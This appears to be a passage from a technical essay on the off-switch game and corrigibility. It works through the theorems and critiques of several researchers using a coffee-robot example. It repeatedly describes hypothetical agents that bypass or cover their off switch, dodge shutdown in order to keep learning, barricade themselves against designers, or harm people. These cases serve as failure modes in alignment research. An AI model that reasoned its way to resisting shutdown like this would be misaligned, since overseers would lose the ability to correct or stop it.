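The human knows U_a but can't write her utility function down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U_a. Suppose the coffee robot is about to bring its owner a coffee she didn't order. There is a 60% chance that she would enjoy it (+10) and a 40% chance that she is giving up caffeine and would hate being tempted (−10). Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the robot waits and the owner presses the switch exactly when she doesn't want the coffee, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

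The robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

where π(U_a) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U_a. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. Here Δ = 6 − 2 = 4, which is the expected loss that the owner prevents (0.4 × 10).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human rational if she lets the robot go ahead whenever U_a is at least 0 and presses the off switch otherwise. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her (Theorem 1). She keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so the result can't be worse on average than always acting or never acting. Even if the robot is 99% sure she wants the coffee, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth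 9.8.

The same arithmetic covers repairs, which they don't discuss. If a frayed cable stops every press from working, the robot's best option is worth 2, compared with 6 if the switch worked. The robot would therefore give up anything less than 4 to mend the cable, whereas the indifferent robot wouldn't give up even 0.1.

### When a press carries no information

Suppose a faulty contact, rather than the owner, trips the switch 40% of the time. The robot stops as often as before, but the stops have nothing to do with what she wants. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from bypassing the switch, so the robot bypasses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike. If the robot models the human as a random process of this sort, waiting can at best tie with the other options, and they liken those ties to the indifference that Soares and colleagues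 obtained.

A robot that is certain of U_a also learns nothing from a press, so waiting is optimal only if the human is rational (Corollary 1). If the robot is sure that the coffee is worth 2, and the owner wrongly presses one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and Δ is −0.2.

Even when the owner never errs, the certain robot is indifferent to deferring, since it gets 2 either way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if communication lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. The uncertain robot in the first example would still wait if asking lowered its payoff by 3.

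### Fallible humans

People do make mistakes, and sometimes the robot should allow for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To model milder errors, they use a *noisily rational* human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β))

An owner with a β close to 0 almost always chooses correctly, and one with a very large β chooses almost at random. With β = 5, the owner makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when 10 is at stake and about 45% of the time when only 1 is at stake.

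Theorem 2 separates the benefit of consulting a fallible human from the cost. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so she overrides it by pressing the off switch. If μ is negative, she overrides it by letting the robot go ahead. The product |μ| · Pr(C) is what the average loss from these overrides would be if they were independent of U_a, as with lightning.

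The first term measures how well her choices track U_a. The slope π′ is how much more likely she is to allow the action when it is worth slightly more. The variance multiplies the slope because the robot has more to gain from a discerning human when it is less certain of U_a. If the average slope is zero or negative, waiting can't beat the alternatives.

The theorem holds for any pattern of human choices, as long as the average slope makes sense. For easy arithmetic, suppose the owner estimates U_a with a normally distributed error and presses if her estimate is negative. With μ = 2, the terms are:

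| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Standard deviation of owner's error | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The uncertain robot still defers to an owner whose errors are as large as its own uncertainty. The more confident robot in the last row does not defer to her, much as the car does not defer to the toddler.

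A confident robot may also refuse to defer to someone who is almost always right. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an AI assistant that could book a hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and first asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

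Neth points out that deferring is different from learning. An assistant that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would never lose by listening. But if 2% of answers were misleading, it would book the hotel even after a "no". It would think there was about an 84% chance that she meant the "no", but booking would lose only 5 on average if she did and gain 45 if she didn't.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence is less useful. Suppose the robot can offer coffee or tea, the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and the evidence gives coffee a 90% chance of being right. A robot that uses the evidence proposes coffee and averages 9, while one made to ignore it might as well choose at random and averages 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in simulations that the robot is most valuable when its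 uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, and that extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more options. Designers are therefore still responsible for the robot's initial beliefs, and a robot that starts out certain that coffee is welcome has no reason to wait and see whether the person presses the off switch.

### Which results survive in a more general game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of normal distributions and a noisily rational human, which make the mathematics convenient. The human has only two choices, so whenever she makes a mistake, she chooses what someone trying to do badly would choose. The paper therefore replaces the fallible human with a rational one whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed. Chance determines U_a and the sign, and the human sees both, but the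 robot sees neither.

The value of waiting is then

E[U | w(a)] = p₊ · r₊ · e₊ + p₋ · (1 − r₋) · e₋

The subscripts mark the cases where U_a is positive (or zero) and negative. In each case, p is the case's probability, e is the average of U_a, and r is the probability that the human chooses correctly. (Their Theorem 9 prints r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof has the right version.) A robot choosing between acting and waiting should act at once exactly when

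p₊ · (1 − r₊) · e₊ > p₋ · r₋ · |e₋|

The left side is the good the human would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm she would correctly prevent. If the owner in the caffeine example makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the two sides are 0.6 and 3.6, so the robot waits.

Theorem 1 still holds because a rational human never blocks a good action, so the left side is 0 and acting can't be strictly better. Corollary 1 also holds. If the robot is certain that the action is good, the right side is 0, and any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes the robot act.

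More uncertainty doesn't always give the robot a stronger incentive to keep its off switch, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw that general lesson. It does for normal distributions with a fixed mean and a rational human. But variance doesn't appear in the condition above, and a higher variance can come with a weaker incentive. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 1% chance of being worth 299 and a 99% chance of being worth −1. The mean is 2, as in the caffeine example, and the variance is about nine times as large (891 compared with 96). Yet a rational human prevents an expected loss of only 0.99, so Δ falls from 4 to 0.99. A robot that thinks the coffee is worth either 1 or 1,000 is very uncertain but gains nothing by waiting, since it should bring the coffee in both cases.

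Wängberg and colleagues present their formula as covering any belief and any pattern of human error, but it also seems to assume that the human's mistakes don't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and the human wrongly blocks half of the actions worth 1 and none of those worth 9. She is right 75% of the time and the average value is 5, so the formula gives 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The true value of waiting is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.75. The noisily rational human also makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the formula would undervalue waiting for her too. The original definition of Δ avoids this problem because it weights each value of U_a by the chance that she allows the action.

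Benavoli and colleagues also find it odd to model a fallible person as someone who minimises her own utility, and they object that the robot in this version never learns her preferences. The first objection matters little, because the reversed sign is just a way of recording how often she errs. The second is more serious, because learning was the point of the original proposal.

In their own version, the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot uses them to form a probability distribution over her utility function and then decides whether to defer. The main results still hold. An uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a rational human, and a certain robot never does best by deferring to a fallible one. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred.

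### Why uncertainty isn't enough

Keeping only an average loses nothing if the robot can't learn more, as with the robot that was unsure whether coffee or tea was the right drink. The algebra is short. Suppose the robot has several candidate utility functions U_θ, each with probability P(θ). If the chance of each outcome *o* depends only on the robot's action *a*, then

Σ_θ P(θ) Σₒ p(o; a) · U_θ(o) = Σₒ p(o; a) · [Σ_θ P(θ) · U_θ(o)]

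The expression in square brackets is the average of the candidates, an ordinary utility function that the robot could maximise instead.

The equation fails in the off-switch game because it assumes that p(o; a) doesn't depend on θ. When the robot waits, the owner uses the switch according to what she wants, so whether coffee arrives depends on θ. The probability becomes p(o; a, θ), which can't move outside the sum over θ. With the faulty contact, the outcome no longer depends on θ, and the averaging argument applies again.

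The game is a special case of CIRL, a model described in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In CIRL, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it by watching her. In one example, a human wants a mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

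If the robot has to choose immediately, it uses the mean, θ = 1/2, and makes 50 of each for an expected value of 50. Suppose instead that it first sees the human make two staples, which in this example she does only if θ is below 1/3. The mean then falls to 1/6, and making 90 staples has an expected value of 75. After that, the robot gets no more information and behaves like one with a fixed θ of 1/6 (Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper).

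### Whose utility function is in doubt?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues often write as if the robot doubts its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* recommends agents with "uncertainty about the utility function they are optimizing", and says its robot differs from the one in the 2015 paper because it "knows that its estimate of utility may be incorrect". *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes the game's agent as "uncertain about its true objective". Taken literally, these descriptions mean the agent would need a variable for its own utility function and a probability for each possible version of it.

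In the formal model, the robot has a probability distribution over U_a, the value of one action to the human, but not over what it should maximise. It maximises the human's utility throughout, and nothing she does can change that objective.

There is still a good case for the self-doubting reading. In the payoff table, the robot's own payoff is U_a, so a robot that doesn't know U_a doesn't know how much it will get. Wängberg and colleagues say the robot is uncertain about the rules of the game. In CIRL, the robot may finish without learning how much reward it earned. If "coffee on the desk" counts as an outcome, this robot doesn't know its own utility function.

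But we can also describe the robot as unsure of an ordinary fact about its owner, as with the robot whose fixed goal was to bring her what she wants. The outcome "coffee on the desk of an owner who wants it" is then worth 10, "coffee on the desk of an owner who is giving up caffeine" is worth −10, and the robot is unsure only which owner it has.

The CIRL paper's mathematics takes this second form. Theorem 1 shows that a single planner can solve the whole game by treating θ as part of the hidden state of the world. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that each state pairs an ordinary situation with a value of θ, and that the human's actions are the planner's observations. So the planner treats θ like any other unobserved fact about the world, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with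 Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) likewise draws CIRL's θ as a variable that the human sees and the robot doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the fixed aim deliberately, because they didn't want a robot that watched people drink coffee in the morning and came to want coffee itself. Their robot has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human" and gets better at it as it learns. They add that the robot "knows" that it is trying to maximise her reward. In the model, this means the robot uses her reward function to score outcomes, which doesn't require self-knowledge. The plain robot likewise uses its own file without representing it.

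The second description is the safer guide to the robot's behaviour because it shows what the robot doesn't doubt. Suppose a technician discovers that the designers meant the robot to serve the whole office, and presses the switch to correct the mistake. The robot's aim is to please its owner, so unless the press indicates what she wants, the robot treats it like the faulty contact and has a reason to prevent it. A robot that doubted its aim might take the press as evidence about that aim, but the off-switch game doesn't describe such a robot.

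### Waiting without a concept of oneself

By the removal test, the waiting robot needs no self-representation. *The Off-Switch Game* explains the robot's reasoning in the first person: if she doesn't switch me off, the action must be good for her. The plain robot can reach the same answer without an "I". Its world model needs only the following facts:

- The owner may or may not want coffee.
- After the robot displays "coffee?" and pauses, she presses the switch if she doesn't want any.
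- No coffee arrives after a press.

Together with the values +10 and −10, these facts give expected values of 6 for waiting, 2 for acting and 0 for switching off. These figures stay the same if we delete any variables for the robot's utility function, beliefs or future versions.

The robot's choice does change if we delete the link between what its owner wants and whether she presses the switch. If the robot still expects a press 40% of the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 1.2 and the robot bypasses the switch. The proposal therefore requires the robot to have a reasonably accurate model of how its owner decides, which is demanding. The game also assumes that she knows the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption.

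The robot's ignorance of itself is harmless partly because it has nothing left to decide in the game after the human answers. If she doesn't press the off switch, the robot does *a* "as promised", and if she does, it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In that theorem, however, the agent makes its own choice after receiving the information.

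Neth explains that the theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. He also quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's remark that the agent must be certain it will then choose the best action. So in a version of the game where the robot hears a yes or no and then decides, it matters how the robot expects itself to update and choose.

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the owner wants coffee, so acting at once is worth 9.8. It could ask first, but it knows about a bug that makes it do the opposite of what she says with probability *q*. Asking is then worth 9.9 × (1 − *q*) − 0.1 × *q* = 9.9 − 10*q*. If *q* is above 1%, this is less than 9.8, so the robot acts without asking. The plain robot has no variable for its own mistakes, so it assumes that it will follow its rule (yes, coffee; no, stop), values asking at 9.9, and asks.

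Neth expects advanced agents to be like the first robot. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and a system that understands that it is a physical machine will realise that its updating can go wrong. Self-knowledge may therefore be an obstacle to deference, as it was to changes of goal. The plain robot's willingness to ask isn't necessarily a virtue, because if it has the same bug without knowing it, it will sometimes ask, hear "no" and bring the coffee anyway. An off switch that works automatically avoids the problem for both robots.

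### One decision and no successors

The off-switch game ends after a single decision, and none of the three moves creates a successor, so Theorem 1 doesn't address the 2015 requirement that a corrigible agent create only corrigible successors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave longer sequences of decisions to future work. They also note that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U_a. A robot with another source, they write, might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide.

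The game can be extended to the trolley that carries cups upstairs. Suppose the robot has to choose the trolley's software before it knows whether the owner wants the coffee, and can't intervene afterwards. The trolley is worth 6 if its software checks the button, because the owner can then stop an unwanted delivery, and 2 if it doesn't. The robot would include the check even if that lowered the value of the delivery by 0.1, whereas the indifferent agent would then leave it out.

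Like causal indifference, this extension depends on a variable for how the trolley responds to a press, which the original game doesn't need.

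## Whether an agent must doubt its own design

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know what its owner wants, but it assumes that the method its designers gave it for finding out is correct. If that method is flawed, the robot can be very uncertain about what its owner wants and still refuse to stop. Since 2015, researchers have disagreed about whether a corrigible agent therefore has to doubt its own design.

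### An error that the uncertainty doesn't cover

Soares and colleagues raised this problem before the off-switch game existed. They imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction without knowing what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

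Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that opiates are better than stimulants. The better drug gives a satisfaction of 100, the other gives 60, and giving neither results in 30. Opiates are worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, so the agent hands them out. When people protest, it takes this as evidence for stimulants. If its confidence in opiates falls to 10%, it switches to stimulants, which are now worth 96, while letting people turn it off is still worth only 30.

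No protest can change that last figure, because both of the agent's hypotheses rank drugged people above undrugged ones. When an agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability,

P(θ | protest) = P(protest | θ) · P(θ) / P(protest)

where θ is a hypothesis about what people want. If P(θ) is 0 at the start, it stays at 0 whatever people do. The programmers left out the hypothesis that people would rather not take drugs, so the agent can't learn it.

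More self-knowledge wouldn't fix this. The agent could have a complete and accurate list of its own hypotheses and still assign a value of 30 to being turned off. It could even know that its programmers had meant something else, as the coffee robot knew that its makers wanted tea when it barricaded its door against them.

### Orders that the robot's model can't explain

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how a similar gap affects a robot that takes orders. At each step, a human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders. If the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate never does worse in expectation than following every order (Theorem 1). A robot that acts on this estimate follows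 every order only if the human never makes mistakes (Theorem 3).

An incorrect model can make the robot disobey for no good reason. Suppose the coffee robot describes coffee only by its strength, which is −1 for weak, 0 for medium and 1 for strong. Its owner orders medium. If the weight on strength is positive, strong coffee scores highest, and if it is negative, weak coffee does. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her something else. Milli and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

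If the designers add a second feature, which is 1 for medium coffee and 0 for the others, medium is best whenever the second weight is larger than the absolute value of the first. Some weights now explain the order, so the robot can follow it. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models are missing features obey less than they should, while irrelevant extra features make robots more obedient. A robot with extra features still does better than one that obeys blindly, but a robot with missing features can do worse. They therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

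They also propose a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that adopts whichever weights make the human's orders most likely should nearly always follow her first order. If it wouldn't, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should become more obedient. In one version, the robot follows every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are accurate, it starts deciding for itself; otherwise it keeps obeying.

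This is a limited form of self-doubt. Something has to compare the robot's predictions with the orders, but a separate program could do that and override the planner, so the planner's world model doesn't need a variable for its own accuracy.

The check is also part of the design, so it can contain mistakes too. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot's model treats two different actions as one. For example, the coffee robot's model might have a single entry, "slow down", for the orders "slow" and "stop". During the trial, the robot passes the owner's orders straight to its wheels, so it stops whenever she says "stop". Its model predicts "slow down" each time and appears accurate. After the trial, the robot chooses "slow down" itself, and its wheels never stop again.

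### A sign error in numbers

Carey's main example is the game in which one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, who knows whether θ is 0 or 1. The robot considers the two equally likely. The faulty robot has a plus sign where the minus sign should be:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the action | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
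| Value of shutting down | 0 | 0 |

Suppose θ is 1 and the human orders the robot to shut down. A robot with the correct sign infers that θ is almost certainly 1, expects to lose about 50 by acting, and shuts down. The faulty robot values the action at 2 + 52*p*, where *p* is its probability that θ is 1. This is at least 2 for any *p*, so the faulty robot prefers acting to shutting down whatever the human orders.

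The order doesn't change *p*. Carey has the robot assume that the human makes the best choice more than 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The faulty robot believes that shutting down is never the best choice, so it concludes that an order to shut down must be a random mistake, which is equally likely for either value of θ. The robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but its uncertainty covers only outcomes that it considers good.

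A wrong prior does the same damage. A robot that has the correct sign but starts out certain that θ is 0 expects the action to yield 2. It too dismisses the order as a mistake, and the human loses 50 whenever θ is 1.

The theorems that favour value learning assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from the evidence, so they don't apply to these robots. Carey argues that a robot could be corrigible in this way only if it were uncertain about everything that might matter. Reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values takes far too much computation, so designers will use shortcuts. Those shortcuts would have to be free of serious errors, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers' other precautions have failed.

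Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that overrides the rest of the system. The robot should also have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, even if its prior and reward function are wrong. Because shutdown would depend on the module rather than on self-doubt, the robot would not need to judge whether its own design is sound. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one.

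### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has a further objection, which he calls the *problem of fully updated deference*. It applies even to a robot that starts out very uncertain and has no bugs in how it learns from people.

Suppose the coffee robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want coffee, tea or cocoa. The right drink is worth 10 if the robot makes it, and a wrong drink is worth 0. If she switches the robot off, she always makes herself the right drink, but less well, so it is worth 7. The robot can also avoid being switched off, watch which tin she reaches for, and then make that drink, but the delay reduces its value by 1.

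| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess | 3.3 |
| Let her switch it off | 7 |
| Dodge the switch, watch, then serve | **9** |

The robot would let her switch it off if its only alternative were to guess, because she knows something that it doesn't. But it can learn what she knows by watching her. Once it has learned this, serving the drink is worth 10 and being switched off is worth 7, so it no longer has a reason to defer. The robot can foresee this, so it avoids being switched off even while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves out this third option of avoiding the switch and learning by watching, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that a robot with another source of information might take it.

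Making the robot believe that it can't learn anything from its owner's behaviour would also remove its reason to trust her choice. If her choice of drink had nothing to do with which drink was right, letting her choose would be worth only 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3, less than guessing. The robot defers only if her behaviour reflects what is valuable, and in that case it can usually learn from her behaviour.

None of this requires the robot to represent itself. The plain robot can adopt the rule "coffee for the coffee tin, tea for the tea tin, cocoa for the cocoa tin" at the start and calculate that the rule is worth 9, without a variable for its later beliefs.

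The owner has little to complain about as long as the right drink is on the robot's list. The danger arises if the designers gave the robot the wrong rule for inferring what she wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so people tell it to let them shut it down, since they will then create a world with plenty of the right colour. The AI instead asks them what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

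### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and the paper on obedience, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He objects that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He argues that an AI that starts with a weak prior will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He treats "keep observing" as another action the AI can propose. Nobody needs to stop the AI from observing if that is certain to be harmless, but if it might do harm, the AI has a reason to let people decide.

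Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop learning. It stops when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, and it then maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects any learning rule that anyone can currently write down to produce an average far from what people value.

Russell also considers a prior that excludes people's true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different. By this he means that people would get at least 99.9% of what they would have got under the true one, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. The 99.9% figure is true by definition, but it doesn't tell designers how to get that close. A rule can predict nearly every drink the owner has chosen and still go badly wrong when the robot uses it to look for the highest-scoring drink.

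Russell also thinks learning values is far easier than writing them down, much as a program that computes square roots is easier to write than a list of answers. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress. But people would need to correct the AI only if its learning rule were imperfect, and in that case the AI wouldn't let them correct the rule.

Astral Codex Ten doesn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky, and says the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's argument shows that a robot defers when its hypotheses include the truth. In the drug example and Carey's sign error they don't, and there Yudkowsky seems to be right, because uncertainty about values doesn't protect people from a badly designed robot.

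### The hard problem of corrigibility

The 2015 paper says that an agent would ideally understand that it may be flawed, but that nobody was close to formalising this. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* develops the idea into the strongest demand for self-representation in this debate. The hard problem is to build an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete, possibly containing their mistakes, and needing to check with them before doing anything drastic. When it calculates that an action has enormous value, it should suspect the calculation and consult the programmers.

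Adding "my design is wrong" to the AI's list of hypotheses isn't enough to make it keep deferring to its programmers. Suppose the coffee robot values a plan at 10 but thinks there is a 10% chance that its formula is wrong and the plan is worth −20. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the robot goes ahead. If its designers also specify how the programmers' behaviour counts as evidence about the formula, the robot has a reason to consult them, but it can then learn all that their behaviour reveals and stop deferring. In Arbital's extreme case, the AI takes the programmers apart to study them molecule by molecule, then acts on its updated beliefs.

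A commenter suggests giving a high probability to utility functions that reward only a small target and assign minus a billion to everything else. Giving these functions a probability of even 1% would take 10 million off the average value of a plan that might miss the target. The robot would take only very small steps until it knew more. But it would still use the designers' formula, which might itself be wrong, to decide when it knew enough.

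Taken literally, the hard problem calls for an agent that represents:

- its own calculations, as results that might be mistaken
- its utility function and its rule for learning from people, as things that the programmers made and may need to change
- what the programmers were trying to build
- its own prediction of how they would correct it, which might also be mistaken

The last item matters because an agent that trusted its prediction could make the correction itself and ignore the programmers. If we delete the first item, the robot has a figure of 10 for its plan and no reason to doubt it, so it acts. This proposal therefore can't work for the plain robot, by the removal test. But the entry says the agent should behave "as if" it had these thoughts, which leaves open whether a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

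Nobody has formalised this kind of doubt. Yudkowsky's most specific lead is a puzzle called *Death in Damascus*. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has told her that whichever city she chooses will be the wrong one. A corrigible agent would similarly believe that whatever it concluded about its goal would be wrong, even after allowing for this belief, so shutting down would be its best choice. Some decision theories can represent the puzzle, but Yudkowsky offers the connection to corrigibility only as a direction for research.

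The Arbital entry describes a hope that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. For example, the AI could imagine that it is building another AI and is prone to errors, then ask how it would want that AI to behave. To do this, it must also represent the design of a successor. Programmers might train the AI to reason this way without a formal theory, but the entry warns that they could hardly test it well enough to rely on it, since the same principle might lead to new behaviour in a more intelligent system. It recommends such training only as a second line of defence, alongside specific measures such as a reliable suspend button.

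### Turner's outside view

Turner's measure of corrigibility ignores what the agent represents, but Turner has also sketched a way for an agent to doubt itself. People often distrust their own reasoning because of its track record. For example, someone who thinks a project will take a week allows extra time if their projects always take longer than they expect. Turner suggests that an AI could take this *outside view* by simulating its own algorithm.

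Suppose the coffee robot is 99% sure that its owner wants it to cover its off switch. Covering the switch is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 9.8. Before acting, the robot runs a copy of its own software with 1,000 imaginary owners whose wishes it knows. In 50 of the runs, the copy becomes 99% sure that the owner wants the switch covered, but it is right in only 10 of them. If the robot relies on this record, the chance that its real owner wants the switch covered is 20%. Covering it is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so the robot leaves the switch uncovered.

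To run this simulation, the robot needs a runnable copy of its own learning and planning software. The copy must leave out the step that starts the simulation, or limit how many times that step repeats, because otherwise each copy would run another copy forever. If we delete the copy from the robot's world model, the robot goes back to its figure of 9.8 and covers the switch. Turner gives pseudocode but no theorem, and says the aim is to describe a kind of reasoning rather than to make a concrete proposal. One unsolved difficulty is how the robot should decide which simulated situations are similar enough to its own.

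The method catches some design errors but misses the kind in the drug example. If the robot updates its beliefs perfectly and draws the imaginary owners from those same beliefs, it will be right in 99% of the cases in which it is 99% sure, so it will learn nothing from the simulation. It learns something only if its software makes mistakes, such as jumping to conclusions. If its model of people is wrong, the imaginary owners will be wrong in the same way. The satisfaction-maximising agent would test itself on imaginary people who all want one drug or the other, and would pass. A commenter raised this objection, and Turner agreed.

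### Serving the overseer's present preferences

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an agent can be corrigible without doubting itself. In an essay also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) describes an *act-based* agent, which serves its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer usually wants the agent to be honest and to stop when told to, so the agent does both. When somebody presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers that, not because the press is evidence about some deeper goal.

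One version of this agent chooses actions by predicting how happy the overseer would be with each. If the coffee robot's owner has just pressed the switch, and the robot predicts that she would rate stopping 9 out of 10, finishing the delivery 3 and covering the switch 0, it stops. The plain robot could do the same, because these predictions are about the owner. It could also let the technician in, as long as it predicted that the owner would object to a barricaded door. Omohundro treated goals that refer to the agent's own utility function as a rare exception to his argument, but Christiano expects powerful AI systems typically to serve people who have preferences about those systems' utility functions.

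This also deals with fully updated deference. However much the robot learns about its owner, it will still predict that she wants it to stop when she presses the switch.

The approach depends on the agent's predictions of approval. If the designers of the satisfaction-maximising agent had defined a person's approval as measured satisfaction, it would predict high approval from people on opiates and carry on. Christiano argues that the crucial predictions are easy. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of someone's values to predict that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He also argues that recognising a plan as deceptive is easier than devising one, and that agents will get better at such predictions as they become more intelligent. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term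 values becomes an adversary as soon as its values differ slightly from the overseer's. He expects this to happen with CIRL, since its model of people will inevitably be wrong somewhere.

Christiano's approach therefore greatly reduces what designers must get right, but doesn't eliminate it. He sets aside whether the predictor will work in situations unlike its training, and grants that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against harm if it fails there.

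Christiano also claims that corrigibility has a *basin of attraction*, meaning that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to become more so. Agents usually prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, including any errors. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, because it knows she would want its approximation of her preferences to improve. Read literally, this step reintroduces self-representation, since the agent must represent its approximation as something that could be better. An agent could avoid this by predicting only that she would approve of an update. Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal".

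On the hard problem, he agrees that corrigible behaviour may be easy to learn, but he doesn't expect the agent to consult an explicit principle about its own flaws. He thinks training would shape how it reasons. If he is right, an agent could behave as Arbital describes without the variables listed above. He sees about a 50–50 chance that researchers can state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and that it will play an important role in analysing AI systems.

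### Corrigibility as the only goal

Christiano's agent is corrigible because its overseer wants it to be. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this idea to large AI models. The model would aim only to empower its *principal*, the person in charge of it, to guide and correct it. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Harms thinks that any grander preferences, even good ones, will become distorted as an AI improves itself, and could lead it to try to take over.

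An agent with this goal doesn't need to believe that anything is wrong with it. Suppose the coffee robot's utility is the number of ways its owner can correct it: the off switch, spoken orders and editing its software. Covering the switch would reduce the number from 3 to 2, so the robot leaves the switch alone even if it is certain its design is perfect. Learning more about the owner's taste in drinks wouldn't change either number, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise either.

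The robot may still need to represent itself. In 2024, Harms defined a corrigible agent as one that robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions. Suppose the coffee robot could save disk space by storing its plans in a format that nobody else can read. It needs a variable for those plans to recognize that this would weaken its owner's power over its thoughts. If we delete the variable, the robot uses the unreadable format to save space, though it can still protect the off switch.

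An earlier version of Harms's definition had the agent reflect on itself as a flawed tool. He dropped the phrase because he thought it put too much weight on how the agent thinks and too little on what it wants, but he expected the word "robustly" to restore most of what was good about it. He explains that robust agents watch for ways they may be damaged or incomplete. The sample training text in Potham and Harms keeps the "flawed tool" phrase and tells the agent to study itself and point out ways people may have designed it badly. In one example, an agent believes it can cut its use of resources to 80% without significant downsides, and asks its principal whether it is right.

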